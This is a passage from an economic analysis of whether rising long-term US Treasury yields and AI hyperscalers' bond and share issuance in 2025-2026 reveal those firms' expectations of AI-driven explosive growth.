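Karoui's data stop when the ten-year yield was about 4.47%, and it rose another 0.84 points by October 5. There are signs that the Federal Reserve also mattered in the autumn. The Straits Times reported that in late September traders expected at least one quarter-point increase by the end of the year and nearly three more by mid-2027. The ten-year yield also rose more than the thirty-year yield, roughly halving the gap between them. This would be expected if traders were raising their forecasts of the Fed's policy rate, because a few years of higher rates take up more of a ten-year bond's life than of a thirty-year bond's. On December 4, after news that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters expected a gain of 85,000, the two-year yield fell by 0.05 points, the ten-year by 0.04 and the thirty-year by 0.03.

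The other conventional explanation is government borrowing, which TwentyFour Asset Management considers more important than AI. It points out that US federal debt has passed $40 trillion, that deficits are well above 6% of GDP, and that Japanese investors, who used to buy long Treasuries at almost any price, can now earn enough at home. Jonathan Hill, an inflation strategist at Barclays, describes a loop in which higher yields raise the government's interest bill, forcing it to borrow more, which pushes yields up again.

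The deficit explains high yields better than the timing of their rise, since the government was already borrowing heavily in October 2025, when yields were low. The Treasury was also still selling its debt at auction without trouble in August 2026, according to the Swiss bank Julius Baer, as reported by Pound Sterling Live.

### AI bonds as extra supply

Investors can absorb only so much interest-rate risk before they want a higher return for it. De Vere and colleagues at the Dallas Fed say AI borrowing adds to that risk through long bonds, pay-fixed swaps and the displacement of bank bonds. When a bank swaps its bonds to floating rates, the dealers on the other side hedge by buying Treasuries, which offsets the interest-rate risk the bonds added. This doesn't happen when a technology company keeps its fixed rate. If an investor buys Meta's bond instead of a bank's, the total debt is the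 same, but investors as a group have to hold more interest-rate risk.

De Vere and colleagues looked for evidence of this in two spreads. Any increase in long-term debt should raise the thirty-year yield relative to the ten-year yield, whoever is borrowing. The gap between Treasury yields and swap rates indicates who the borrower is. Treasury yields should rise relative to swap rates if the government sells the extra debt, and fall relative to them if AI companies sell bonds or pay fixed on swaps.

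They then measured how strongly each price moved with the ten-year term premium, using three common estimates. The gap between ten- and thirty-year yields had become more sensitive to the premium under all three estimates. The margin of thirty-year Treasury yields over swap rates had become less sensitive under two and slightly more sensitive under the third. They had predicted roughly this divergence for borrowing outside the government.

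The test is clever but indirect, because looser rules on how many Treasuries banks can hold would also lower Treasury yields relative to swap rates. It also dates from February 2026, before the main rise in yields. The table suggests that supply mattered most around the period the test measured, because the gap between ten- and thirty-year yields widened from 0.59 to 0.68 percentage points in the last ten weeks of 2025, as the hyperscalers' borrowing took off, and then narrowed sharply during 2026. Supply may have kept it from narrowing further.

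Estimates of the new supply vary. In February De Vere and colleagues expected AI-related bonds to add about an eighth as much interest-rate risk in 2026 as Treasury borrowing. By June Ramaswamy, one of those colleagues, put the figure at roughly 15%, BNN Bloomberg reported. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) gives a fifth, because the five hyperscalers sold about $160 billion of dollar debt in nine months while the Treasury sold $800 billion of ten-, twenty- and thirty-year securities. That comparison overstates AI's share, since it includes the companies' shorter-maturity notes but leaves out the government's.

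The most direct measurement of the effect on yields comes from the same analysis, by Leilei Lu and Fan Xia of AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. Lu and Xia examined 14 hyperscaler bond sales between January 2023 and October 2026, leaving out two that coincided with major economic news. On days when a company announced a sale, the ten-year yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more than on other days. Real yields rose by 0.031 points more and the term premium by 0.025, while expected inflation and expected short-term rates showed no significant change.

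Fourteen effects of that size add up to 0.53 points. Even if none of them had faded, they would account for about two-fifths of the rise in the ten-year yield between its October 2025 low and its October 2026 peak, and some of the 14 sales came before that period. Lu and Xia mention research from the Bank for International Settlements suggesting that the effect of a sale doesn't last. A temporary effect would make sense if it comes partly from buyers who sell Treasuries to hedge their new bonds. On the other hand, investors often see large sales coming, so yields may have moved before the announcement. Amazon's surprise sale in July had a bigger effect than most. Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America thought it helped lift the ten-year yield by 0.08 points.

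MSCI gave reasons in September to expect the supply effect to weaken. AI bonds compete most directly with Treasuries when their spreads are very small, and spreads on many of them have risen towards those of ordinary investment-grade companies. Wider spreads also make borrowing less attractive. Banks may be near the limit of what they can do for the hyperscalers, because they limit their exposure to each company by buying default insurance, and its price has risen even faster than the spreads.

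MSCI also accepts that borrowing on this scale could raise yields on all debt even if the bonds are poor substitutes for Treasuries. That seems closer to what happened over the summer. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* reports that thirty-year Treasury yields and the spreads on thirty-year hyperscaler bonds rose together from late June. Specialists were still arguing about the size of the effect in November, according to Baird-Remba's *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (2026).

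### Did investors start to expect more growth?

If transformative AI were the reason long-term yields rose, the rise should be in real yields. It mostly was, as Hill observed in June, and the December figures still look this way. Hill thought the pattern fitted an AI investment boom. But the same pattern would appear if investors trusted the central bank to contain an oil shock, because they would expect higher short-term rates and no lasting inflation. Hill's observation is therefore evidence against an ordinary inflation scare, but it doesn't show whether yields rose because of AI or because investors expected the Fed to raise rates.

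AI can also raise real yields without the growth expectations that drive the Ramsey rule. An investment boom pushes up rates because companies need savings now, whether or not their data centers ever pay for themselves. A railway bubble would have the same effect. A fund manager quoted by BNN Bloomberg put AI capital spending in mid-2026 at $750 billion to $850 billion a year. The Institute of International Finance and Barclays both expect AI to raise the neutral rate, the real short-term rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy, and Reuters reports that both emphasize investment demand. Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that the existing evidence gives little support even to this milder claim.

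On December 3, ten-year real yields were 0.38 percentage points below thirty-year ones, whereas a strong belief that AI will arrive soon would put them above. The narrowing gap between ten- and thirty-year yields could in principle reflect a growing belief of that kind, but long yields tended to fall around the release of new AI models up to the end of 2025.

### Why the rise doesn't vindicate the borrowers

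Suppose five companies sell long-term bonds to pay for data centers and have no view about economic growth. Yields have to rise by 0.3 percentage points to attract enough buyers. Each company now has a paper gain on the bonds it sold before the rise, but pays more interest on those it sells afterwards. The companies' own borrowing caused the rise, though an outsider who looked only at the dates would conclude that all five had predicted it.

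A careful treasurer might have foreseen part of the rise in yields. Baker and colleagues wrote that firms have no inside information about the course of interest rates, but the companies that sold $182 billion of bonds in ten months may be a partial exception, because each knows its own spending plans before lenders do. Someone at Meta who expected the whole industry to borrow heavily had a reason to borrow early. Forecasting that supply of bonds requires only a belief that data center spending will continue, which people with very long AI timelines can also hold.

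The rise in long-term yields supports a claim about AI firms' timelines only if it came from expected growth and the firms expected that growth when they borrowed. The evidence that it came from expected growth is weak, and yields alone can't establish what the firms expected.

### What the companies sold once yields were high

AI firms' borrowing after yields rose is more useful evidence of their timelines. A treasurer who borrows long when rates look low would likely have switched to shorter debt by the autumn of 2026, when long yields were the highest in over twenty years. A treasurer who expected AI to push rates far higher would likely have kept selling long bonds, because even 6% would look cheap.

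The hyperscalers kept selling long-term bonds. Their dollar bonds from January to September 2026 had an average maturity of 16.5 years, by AMRO's count. Meta's sale in October 2025 averaged 19 years and Alphabet's in February 2026 averaged 15, so the group's average doesn't suggest a shift toward longer or shorter debt. Every large sale from July to October still included 40-year bonds. TwentyFour Asset Management wrote that the companies had absorbed a large rise in their funding costs and "changed nothing".

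They did so even though lenders were charging more for long debt. Karoui shows that by late May, spreads on the hyperscalers' thirty-year bonds had widened relative to those on their ten-year bonds, which had not happened at other non-financial companies. Orders for hyperscaler bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July, according to the economist Torsten Slok, quoted by Ma (2026) in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*. In July, Amazon had to offer 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of extra yield on its longest bonds. Demand recovered for Alphabet's sale in August.

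Most of the few small signs of change point towards shorter debt. Alphabet's longest dollar bond was fifty years in November 2025 and forty in both of its 2026 sales. Amazon's July sale stopped at forty years, so it presumably sold its notes due in 2076 in March. Alphabet and Microsoft added two-year notes. The best evidence of lengthening comes from before most of the rise in yields. By Karoui's figures, the hyperscalers had sold roughly $107 billion of dollar debt in 2026 by late May, of which about $32 billion, or 30%, was thirty-year bonds. The share in Meta's 2025 sale was 22%, though this compares a group with a single company.

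TwentyFour Asset Management also points out that 41% of the hyperscalers' bonds from 2025 and 2026 mature in more than 15 years, compared with 16% of an index of US corporate bonds. The index includes old bonds that are closer to maturity, so new bonds will almost always have longer maturities than the index. About 45% of the bonds Microsoft sold in 2016 and 2017 were due in more than ten years. By that comparison, the hyperscalers are borrowing as a big technology company did before the AI boom.

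A company that expected much higher rates would have kept issuing long-term debt, but so would one whose treasurer looked only at the gap between long and short rates. The extra cost of borrowing for thirty years instead of five was smaller in Microsoft's October 2026 sale than in Meta's a year earlier, so by that measure long-term debt had become a better deal despite the higher coupon. A company with data centers under construction also needs the money whatever rates are.

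One pattern in Karoui's figures fits the view that hyperscalers expect AI to raise interest rates worldwide. They sold bonds of 25 years or more in euros, yen and Swiss francs, the low-rate currencies that best suit a bet on such a rise. Karoui attributes this to investors' limits on how much they hold of one issuer, and notes that corporate bonds this long are unusual in euros and francs. His explanation seems more likely, because Alphabet also sold long bonds in sterling and Canadian dollars, which suit that bet less well.

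The timing of the sales fits worst with the idea that borrowers expected AI to raise interest rates soon. A company that expected this should have borrowed well before it needed the money. Microsoft, which is as close to OpenAI as any large company, waited until October 29, 2026. The Treasury yield underlying the thirty-year part of its sale was about 5.30%, or 0.64 percentage points higher than on the day Meta sold in 2025. The delay costs Microsoft $6.4 million a year on every $1 billion of thirty-year notes. Alphabet told investors in August that it planned to sell dollar bonds twice a year (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). A regular schedule is sensible for a company with steady bills, but it makes little sense for one trying to borrow before rates jump. Meta sold its first euro bonds in early November and paid about 1.4 times what Alphabet had paid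 to borrow in euros (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*).

### What Meta's 2025 notes are worth

Long-term bonds from AI firms have fallen in price. TrendForce reported in August that the falls were especially noticeable at maturities of ten years or more, and that the yield on one thirty-year SpaceX bond had risen from about 6.7% at sale to 7.3%. That yield implies a price of roughly $93 per $100 of face value.

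Meta's notes due in 2065 would have traded at roughly $86 per $100 of face value on December 4, 2026, if their yield had risen in line with Treasury yields and hyperscalers' spreads. The thirty-year Treasury yield was 0.73 points higher that day than when the notes were sold. TwentyFour Asset Management estimates that hyperscalers' spreads widened by around 0.30 points, and Alphabet's forty-year spread rose by at least that much between February and August. Adding both increases to the notes' original 5.76% yield gives 6.79%. The rise in Treasury yields alone would have lowered the price to about $90, so interest rates account for roughly $10 of the $14 fall and the wider spread for $4. The same method gives a price of about $83 at the October 5 peak in yields.

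The spread could account for more of the fall. Atkins reported that the spread on Microsoft's notes due in 2057 widened by 0.15 points in October alone, and if Meta's spread has widened by 0.45 points in total, that explains about a third of the fall. JPMorgan's strategists think spreads have widened because investors expect the supply of bonds to keep growing. For Oracle, there is also doubt about repayment, since the yearly cost of insuring its debt rose from about 0.3% to 1.5% of the amount insured in the year to June 2026. Neither cause is related to faster economic growth.

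At a price of $86 per $100 of face value, the $4.5 billion of notes give Meta a paper gain of about $630 million compared with selling new forty-year notes today. Meta is not yet ahead compared with renewing five-year debt. Microsoft paid 5.20% for five years in October 2026, and Meta would probably have paid a little more, but that is still less than the 5.75% it owes until 2065. If five-year rates stayed where they are, the forty-year notes would not be the cheaper choice, even with long yields at their highest in more than twenty years.

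## How much expected growth the borrowing choices imply

After a year of rising yields, Meta's longest notes still cost more than five-year debt would. If Meta sold long notes as a bet on AI, its managers must have expected rates to rise much more than they did, and a rise that large would probably require unusually fast economic growth. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how fast. The figures below are calculated from the terms of one bond and depend heavily on the assumptions.

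### From one bond to a growth forecast

Meta's thirty-year notes from October 2025 are the best bond to use, because thirty years is long enough to capture nearly all the gain from an early jump in rates. They pay 5.625%, and the five-year notes Meta sold the same day pay 4.200%. Borrowing for the longer term costs 1.425 percentage points more a year, or $93 million a year on the $6.5 billion of thirty-year notes Meta sold.

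The thirty-year notes save Meta $19.30 per $100 in present value if rates jump by five points in year five, and cost it $21.90 if rates never jump. The notes therefore break even if the jump has a 53% probability, as mentioned earlier.

Under the Ramsey rule, with a coefficient of 1 for aversion to uneven consumption, each extra point of growth adds about a point to the real interest rate. If inflation doesn't change, a five-point jump in interest rates therefore means that growth rises from about 2% a year to 7%. A 53% chance of that jump raises expected growth by about 2.7 points. So if Meta's treasurer chose the thirty-year notes only to minimize average cost, the treasurer expected growth after 2030 to average at least 4.7% a year.

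The table changes the assumptions. The first row is the calculation above, and each later row changes only what it names.

| Assumption | Break-even chance of a jump | Extra growth if rates jump, in points | Expected extra growth, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point jump, full cost gap, one point on rates per point of growth | 53% | 5 | 2.7 |
| Jump of 3 points | 76% | 3 | 2.3 |
| Jump of 28 points (growth of 30%) | 28% | 28 | 7.8 |
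| Half of the cost gap counts | 29% | 5 | 1.4 |
| A quarter of the cost gap counts | 15% | 5 | 0.7 |
| Meta counts each dollar saved after a jump twice | 36% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Meta buys the notes back at face value in year five if rates haven't jumped | 24% | 5 | 1.2 |
| Rates rise 0.53 points per point of growth | 53% | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Rates rise 2 points per point of growth | 53% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Half the gap, dollars counted twice, 2 points per point of growth | 17% | 2.5 | 0.4 |

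The third row is for someone who thinks AI will either produce explosive growth around 2030 or change nothing. That person would have to put the chance of explosive growth at 28% or more for the notes to pay off for Meta on average. This threshold would not drop below 23% however high interest rates went, because Meta can gain at most the full value of what it owes.

Adjusting for the term premium lowers the break-even chance the most, because only that part of the gap between five-year and thirty-year rates is a real extra cost. If none of the gap were a premium, the break-even chance would be zero and the notes would be no evidence of the firms' timelines. Economists' estimates of the premium differ.

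If rates jumped when lenders were scarce and data centers were half built, a risk-averse Meta would value a dollar saved then more than a dollar of extra interest in a quiet year. Counting each dollar saved twice lowers the break-even probability to 36%. The link between growth and rates doesn't affect this probability, but it changes how much growth the probability implies. The forecast data of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an estimate of 0.53 for that link, which nearly doubles the implied growth.

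### Why one choice can't settle the matter

Write L for the loss if rates never jump, W for the gain if they do, p for the chance of a jump and m for the weight Meta puts on a dollar saved after one. Choosing the thirty-year notes on cost grounds means that

p × m × W ≥ (1 − p) × L

This single inequality has five unknowns even before growth is included, because W depends on the size and date of the jump and L depends on the term premium. A treasurer who thinks a small jump is very likely satisfies it, and so does one who gives a huge jump a modest chance. The inequality also can't separate growth from extinction risk. In the Ramsey rule, an extinction risk of about 5% a year would raise rates by five percentage points with no extra growth.

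The inequality gives a lower bound on p, the probability of a jump, once every other number is fixed, so a treasurer who is 95% sure of a jump would choose the same bond as one who is 54% sure.

Even that bound holds only if Meta was betting on rates, and Meta's own sale suggests that it wasn't. On the same day, it sold $4 billion of five-year notes. By the same reasoning, choosing those notes to minimize cost would mean that Meta thought the chance of a jump was below 53%. The two choices would then be consistent only if Meta put the chance at exactly 53%, which is implausible. A company that cares only about average cost should borrow everything at whichever maturity it expects to be cheapest. One that spreads its debt across six maturities cares about something else, such as how much it must repay in any one year, and in that case the lower bound on p is zero.

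### How a believer would borrow

The amount a firm borrows is better evidence of its expectations than its choice of a single bond, because people bet more when they are confident. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe two trades for an investor who expects interest rates to rise. The first is to short long-dated government bonds, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less after yields rise. They calculate that if rates rose by three percentage points, privately held Treasuries would lose about $2 trillion of their $17 trillion value, and they count at least $1 trillion of that as profit available to investors. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about shorting thirty-year government bonds. The second trade is to borrow at today's rates before they rise.

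They warn that a bet on rising interest rates can lose in two ways. Rates may fall first, forcing a trader who can't cover the losses to give up too early. Or AI may kill everyone before bond buyers notice, so the bet never pays.

A large company can make the same bet with less risk by selling thirty-year bonds and holding the proceeds in short-dated Treasuries, because its bondholders can't demand early repayment when rates fall.

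Suppose Meta had sold an extra $100 billion of thirty-year notes in October 2025, at the same coupon, and bought five-year Treasuries, which then yielded about 3.7%. This would have cost it $1.9 billion a year. If interest rates then jumped five percentage points in 2030, Meta would have $100 billion in cash and owe payments worth $56.5 billion. Lenders would have wanted a higher coupon on a sale that size, but a company sure of explosive growth would have paid it.

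A company confident of a boom would borrow far more than it planned to spend, at a fixed rate, before bond buyers also expected one. It would avoid selling shares, because new shareholders would be entitled to a share of the resulting profits indefinitely, while bondholders would receive only fixed payments.

### What the balance sheets show

As far as Meta's and Oracle's accounts show, the companies kept their rates fixed, but they had done so before the AI boom. A more useful test is whether they borrowed more than they needed.

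| Company and date | Debt | Cash and securities | Market value | Debt as a share of cash | Debt as a share of market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, end of 2025 | $46.5 billion | $126.8 billion | about $3.6 trillion | 37% | 1.3% |
| Alphabet, autumn 2026 | about $128 billion | – | about $3.6 trillion | – | 3.6% |
| Meta, spring 2026 | $58.8 billion | at least $53.4 billion | $1.49 trillion | at most 110% | 3.9% |

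The first row comes from Gerut. The debt in the second row is the $99.4 billion of notes that Alphabet owed at the end of June plus the $28.7 billion it sold in the third quarter, ignoring any repayments. Alphabet had about 12.2 billion shares in mid-July, and they traded at $293.09 after hours on October 28, according to 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026). Meta's April bond sale came after the date in the table and would raise its last figure to 5.6%.

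Oracle owed about $124 billion in early 2026, nearly 30% of the $420 billion total that Gerut gives for the five hyperscalers. Together, the five still had more cash than debt at the end of 2025.

Alphabet's debt nearly tripled in nine months but remains small for a company of its size. If Alphabet owed 10% of its market value, or $360 billion, interest at 5.75% would come to about $21 billion a year. Its operating profit was $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Borrowing that much would take time, since all five hyperscalers together sold only $182 billion of dollar bonds in the first ten months of the year. Lenders also consider obligations other than bonds, and Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031. Still, Alphabet had room for much more fixed-rate debt if it wanted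 it.

Alphabet did raise money before it needed it, but by quarters rather than years. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company's spending on property and equipment reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, 121% of the cash its operations brought in. Its free cash flow, the operating cash left after that spending, totaled negative $15 billion over the second and third quarters. From June to September, it raised about $62 billion from new shares and $28.7 billion from new notes, about six times the shortfall.

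This borrowing looks larger than Alphabet needed only if its 2027 spending is left out. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, puts expected capital spending at $200 billion for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027. Alphabet's operations brought in about $180 billion over the past twelve months. If they brought in the same in 2027, the shortfall would be around $120 billion, more than everything Alphabet raised between June and September. Alphabet seems to have been raising money for data centers in advance, which a company with no view on interest rates would also do.

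### Alphabet's share sale

On June 1, 2026, Alphabet announced that it would sell $80 billion of stock, an odd move for a company that had been buying back its own shares a year earlier. The decision is probably the best single piece of evidence on how Alphabet's managers weigh taking on debt against giving up ownership.

Alphabet's equity offerings grew to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), but much of that is not money for AI. The total includes a $40 billion programme for selling shares gradually on the open market. Alphabet expects to use about $30 billion of the proceeds to pay taxes that fall due when employees receive their shares. The remaining $50 billion closed in June and consists of $20.7 billion of ordinary shares, $19.3 billion of preferred shares that turn into ordinary ones in 2029, and $10 billion of shares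 that Berkshire Hathaway bought directly.

If the economy grew by 30% a year for ten years and Alphabet's share price only kept pace, the $50 billion of stock would be worth about $690 billion in 2036. If Alphabet had instead borrowed the $50 billion at 5.75% and let the interest compound, it would owe about $87 billion. Managers who were confident of explosive growth, and of Alphabet's place in it, would therefore have expected selling stock to cost their shareholders about $600 billion more than taking on a debt that the company could easily carry.

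Some of the terms suggest more optimism about growth. Alphabet spent part of the proceeds on *capped calls*, contracts that pay out if its share price rises and so offset some of the stock it must hand over in 2029. Managers who expected the price to fall would have had little reason to buy them. But the payout stops growing once the share price passes a set level, so existing shareholders are exposed to further dilution if the price rises far above it, the case that would matter most to someone expecting explosive growth.

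The other explanation is caution about credit. Alphabet (2026) described the sale as funding its investments "in a balanced way while retaining a healthy balance sheet", and noted that it had borrowed over $85 billion in a year. Borrowing another $50 billion at once would have raised its total debt by nearly half. Lenders were also getting nervous. In July, Moody's still considered most of the companies' finances very strong but saw "a material shift in the structure of their balance sheets", and the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt had reached 2.12% of the amount insured, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. A company that expects to borrow for years has good reason to protect its rating now. Oracle also planned to split its 2026 fundraising of $45 billion to $50 billion between debt and shares.

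Caution about credit is a real motive for selling shares instead of borrowing, but a weak one for managers confident of a boom. If an extra $50 billion of debt had widened Alphabet's spread by 0.3 percentage points on the next $120 billion it borrowed, the added interest would have been $360 million a year, which is trivial next to $600 billion. Managers who sold shares to avoid that cost were unsure either that a boom was coming or that Alphabet would win it.

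The second kind of doubt is compatible with short timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2032 but thinks a rival may own it would want to share the risk with new shareholders, who have no claim to repayment if things go badly. The sale is therefore evidence against a confident forecast of explosive growth led by Alphabet, but hardly any evidence against a one-in-five chance of explosive growth. Alphabet also turned out to have sold at a good price, since the Class A shares Berkshire bought for $351.81 each were worth 17% less by October 28.

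### Growth implied by the data centers themselves

The firms' spending may reveal more about expected growth than their bonds, which reveal little. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, of the investment firm Point72, apply revealed preference to data center spending in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). They ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for the five hyperscalers' spending to break even.

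They start from 2022, when the five companies invested $155 billion. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the spending in 2022 just replaced what wore out, so the companies owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. Then comes a boom that multiplies productivity by B. In their model, the amount of capital that a company wants grows in proportion to its productivity, so the companies expand their stock by the same factor B and afterwards replace a quarter of the larger stock each year. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which gives

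2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B)

The first term covers replacing worn-out equipment in the first year, the second covers the expansion, and the third covers replacing equipment over the next three years. Solving for B gives about 2.7. Unlike the bond calculation, this method doesn't involve guessing the return investors require, because that return cancels out.

The 2027 spending, $1,090 billion, is 44% of the total, and Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts and company statements because no company had given formal guidance. With spending only through 2026, the same method gives a factor of about 2.0. If the equipment lost a tenth of its value each year instead of a quarter, the factor would be 1.9. But in Wachter and Wachter's slides, moving the expansion to the end of the period, which fits the actual pattern of spending better, raises the factor to between 3.4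 and 5.0. Alphabet's plans have also grown beyond the numbers they used.

The factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. If one belief about AI drove both the building and the borrowing, Microsoft, with the second-largest factor, should have been among the first to lock in long-term funding, but it was the last of the five to sell bonds. Oracle has the largest factor and very long debt, but its factor is high partly because it spent only $5 billion in 2022. It also has the weakest credit of the five, which is reason enough to borrow long.

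A boom of 2.7 applies to AI capital, which produced only about 3% of output before the boom, so it affects the whole economy far less. To model further growth, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2028 and 2029.

| Scenario | Further booms | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030, in points | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4 | 8.0% |
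| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7 | 19.0% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2 | 38.7% |

Only the first row is based on the companies' spending. The 50% means that nobody knows, as Jessica Wachter explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026). Investment therefore implies about 5 points of growth over seven years, or 0.8 points a year, which she compares with the information technology boom of the 1990s. That is impressive growth, but far less than most people mean by transformative AI. Even the singularity scenario adds about 8 points a year, well short of 30%.

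The estimate of 5 points could be too low, because the model leaves out any benefit that cheap AI brings to other industries. It could also be too high, because managers may share the enthusiasm that led companies to lay too much fiber-optic cable in the 1990s, or because each may be building for a market that only one of them can win. Because it could be too high, the slides treat the factor of 2.7 as an upper bound on the true gain in productivity. The same factor is closer to a lower bound on the gain managers expect, since they presumably hope to do better than break even.

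### What the same model implies for interest rates

Wachter and Wachter also work out where safe interest rates would settle after 2030, assuming a 4% chance of a new boom each year. They get the 4% from share prices, so it reflects investors' beliefs, not the companies'. They hold aversion to uneven consumption at 1, as in the growth calculation for Meta's notes, and vary risk aversion separately. The last column shows the extreme case in which AI makes up the whole economy.

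| Risk aversion | No AI | Moderate | Singularity | AI is the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 4.11% | 4.81% | 5.85% |
| 3 | 3.63% | 3.81% | 4.18% | 4.16% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.26% | 3.36% | 3.18% |

Rates rise in every case, but not by much, because uncertainty about future booms offsets much of the effect of higher expected growth. In the last column, the booms add about 3.7 points a year to expected growth. Each added point of growth raises the safe rate by about 0.5 points if risk aversion is 1, by 0.14 if it is 3, and by 0.02 if it is 6. The figure for risk aversion of 1 happens to match the 0.53 in the forecast data of Chow and colleagues. If risk aversion is 3, the five-point jump required for Meta's notes would take about 35 points of extra growth.

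The model is much simplified, and Wachter and Wachter think it understates the effect on rates, because consumption would keep catching up for years after each boom. But Treasury yields could rise by less than the table suggests, because faster growth would make US government debt safer. They estimate this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the increase.

This weakens the case for treating the bonds and the data centers as evidence of the same belief. Suppose someone at Meta accepted the model, with a risk aversion of 3, and expected safe rates to rise by half a point. Thirty-year notes cost 1.43 points more than five-year ones. Even if the rise were certain and came in year five, and only half of that gap counted as a cost, the long notes would lose money compared with the five-year ones. A manager could therefore believe in AI enough to spend $135 billion on it in a year and still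 have no reason, on this view of interest rates, to borrow for thirty years.
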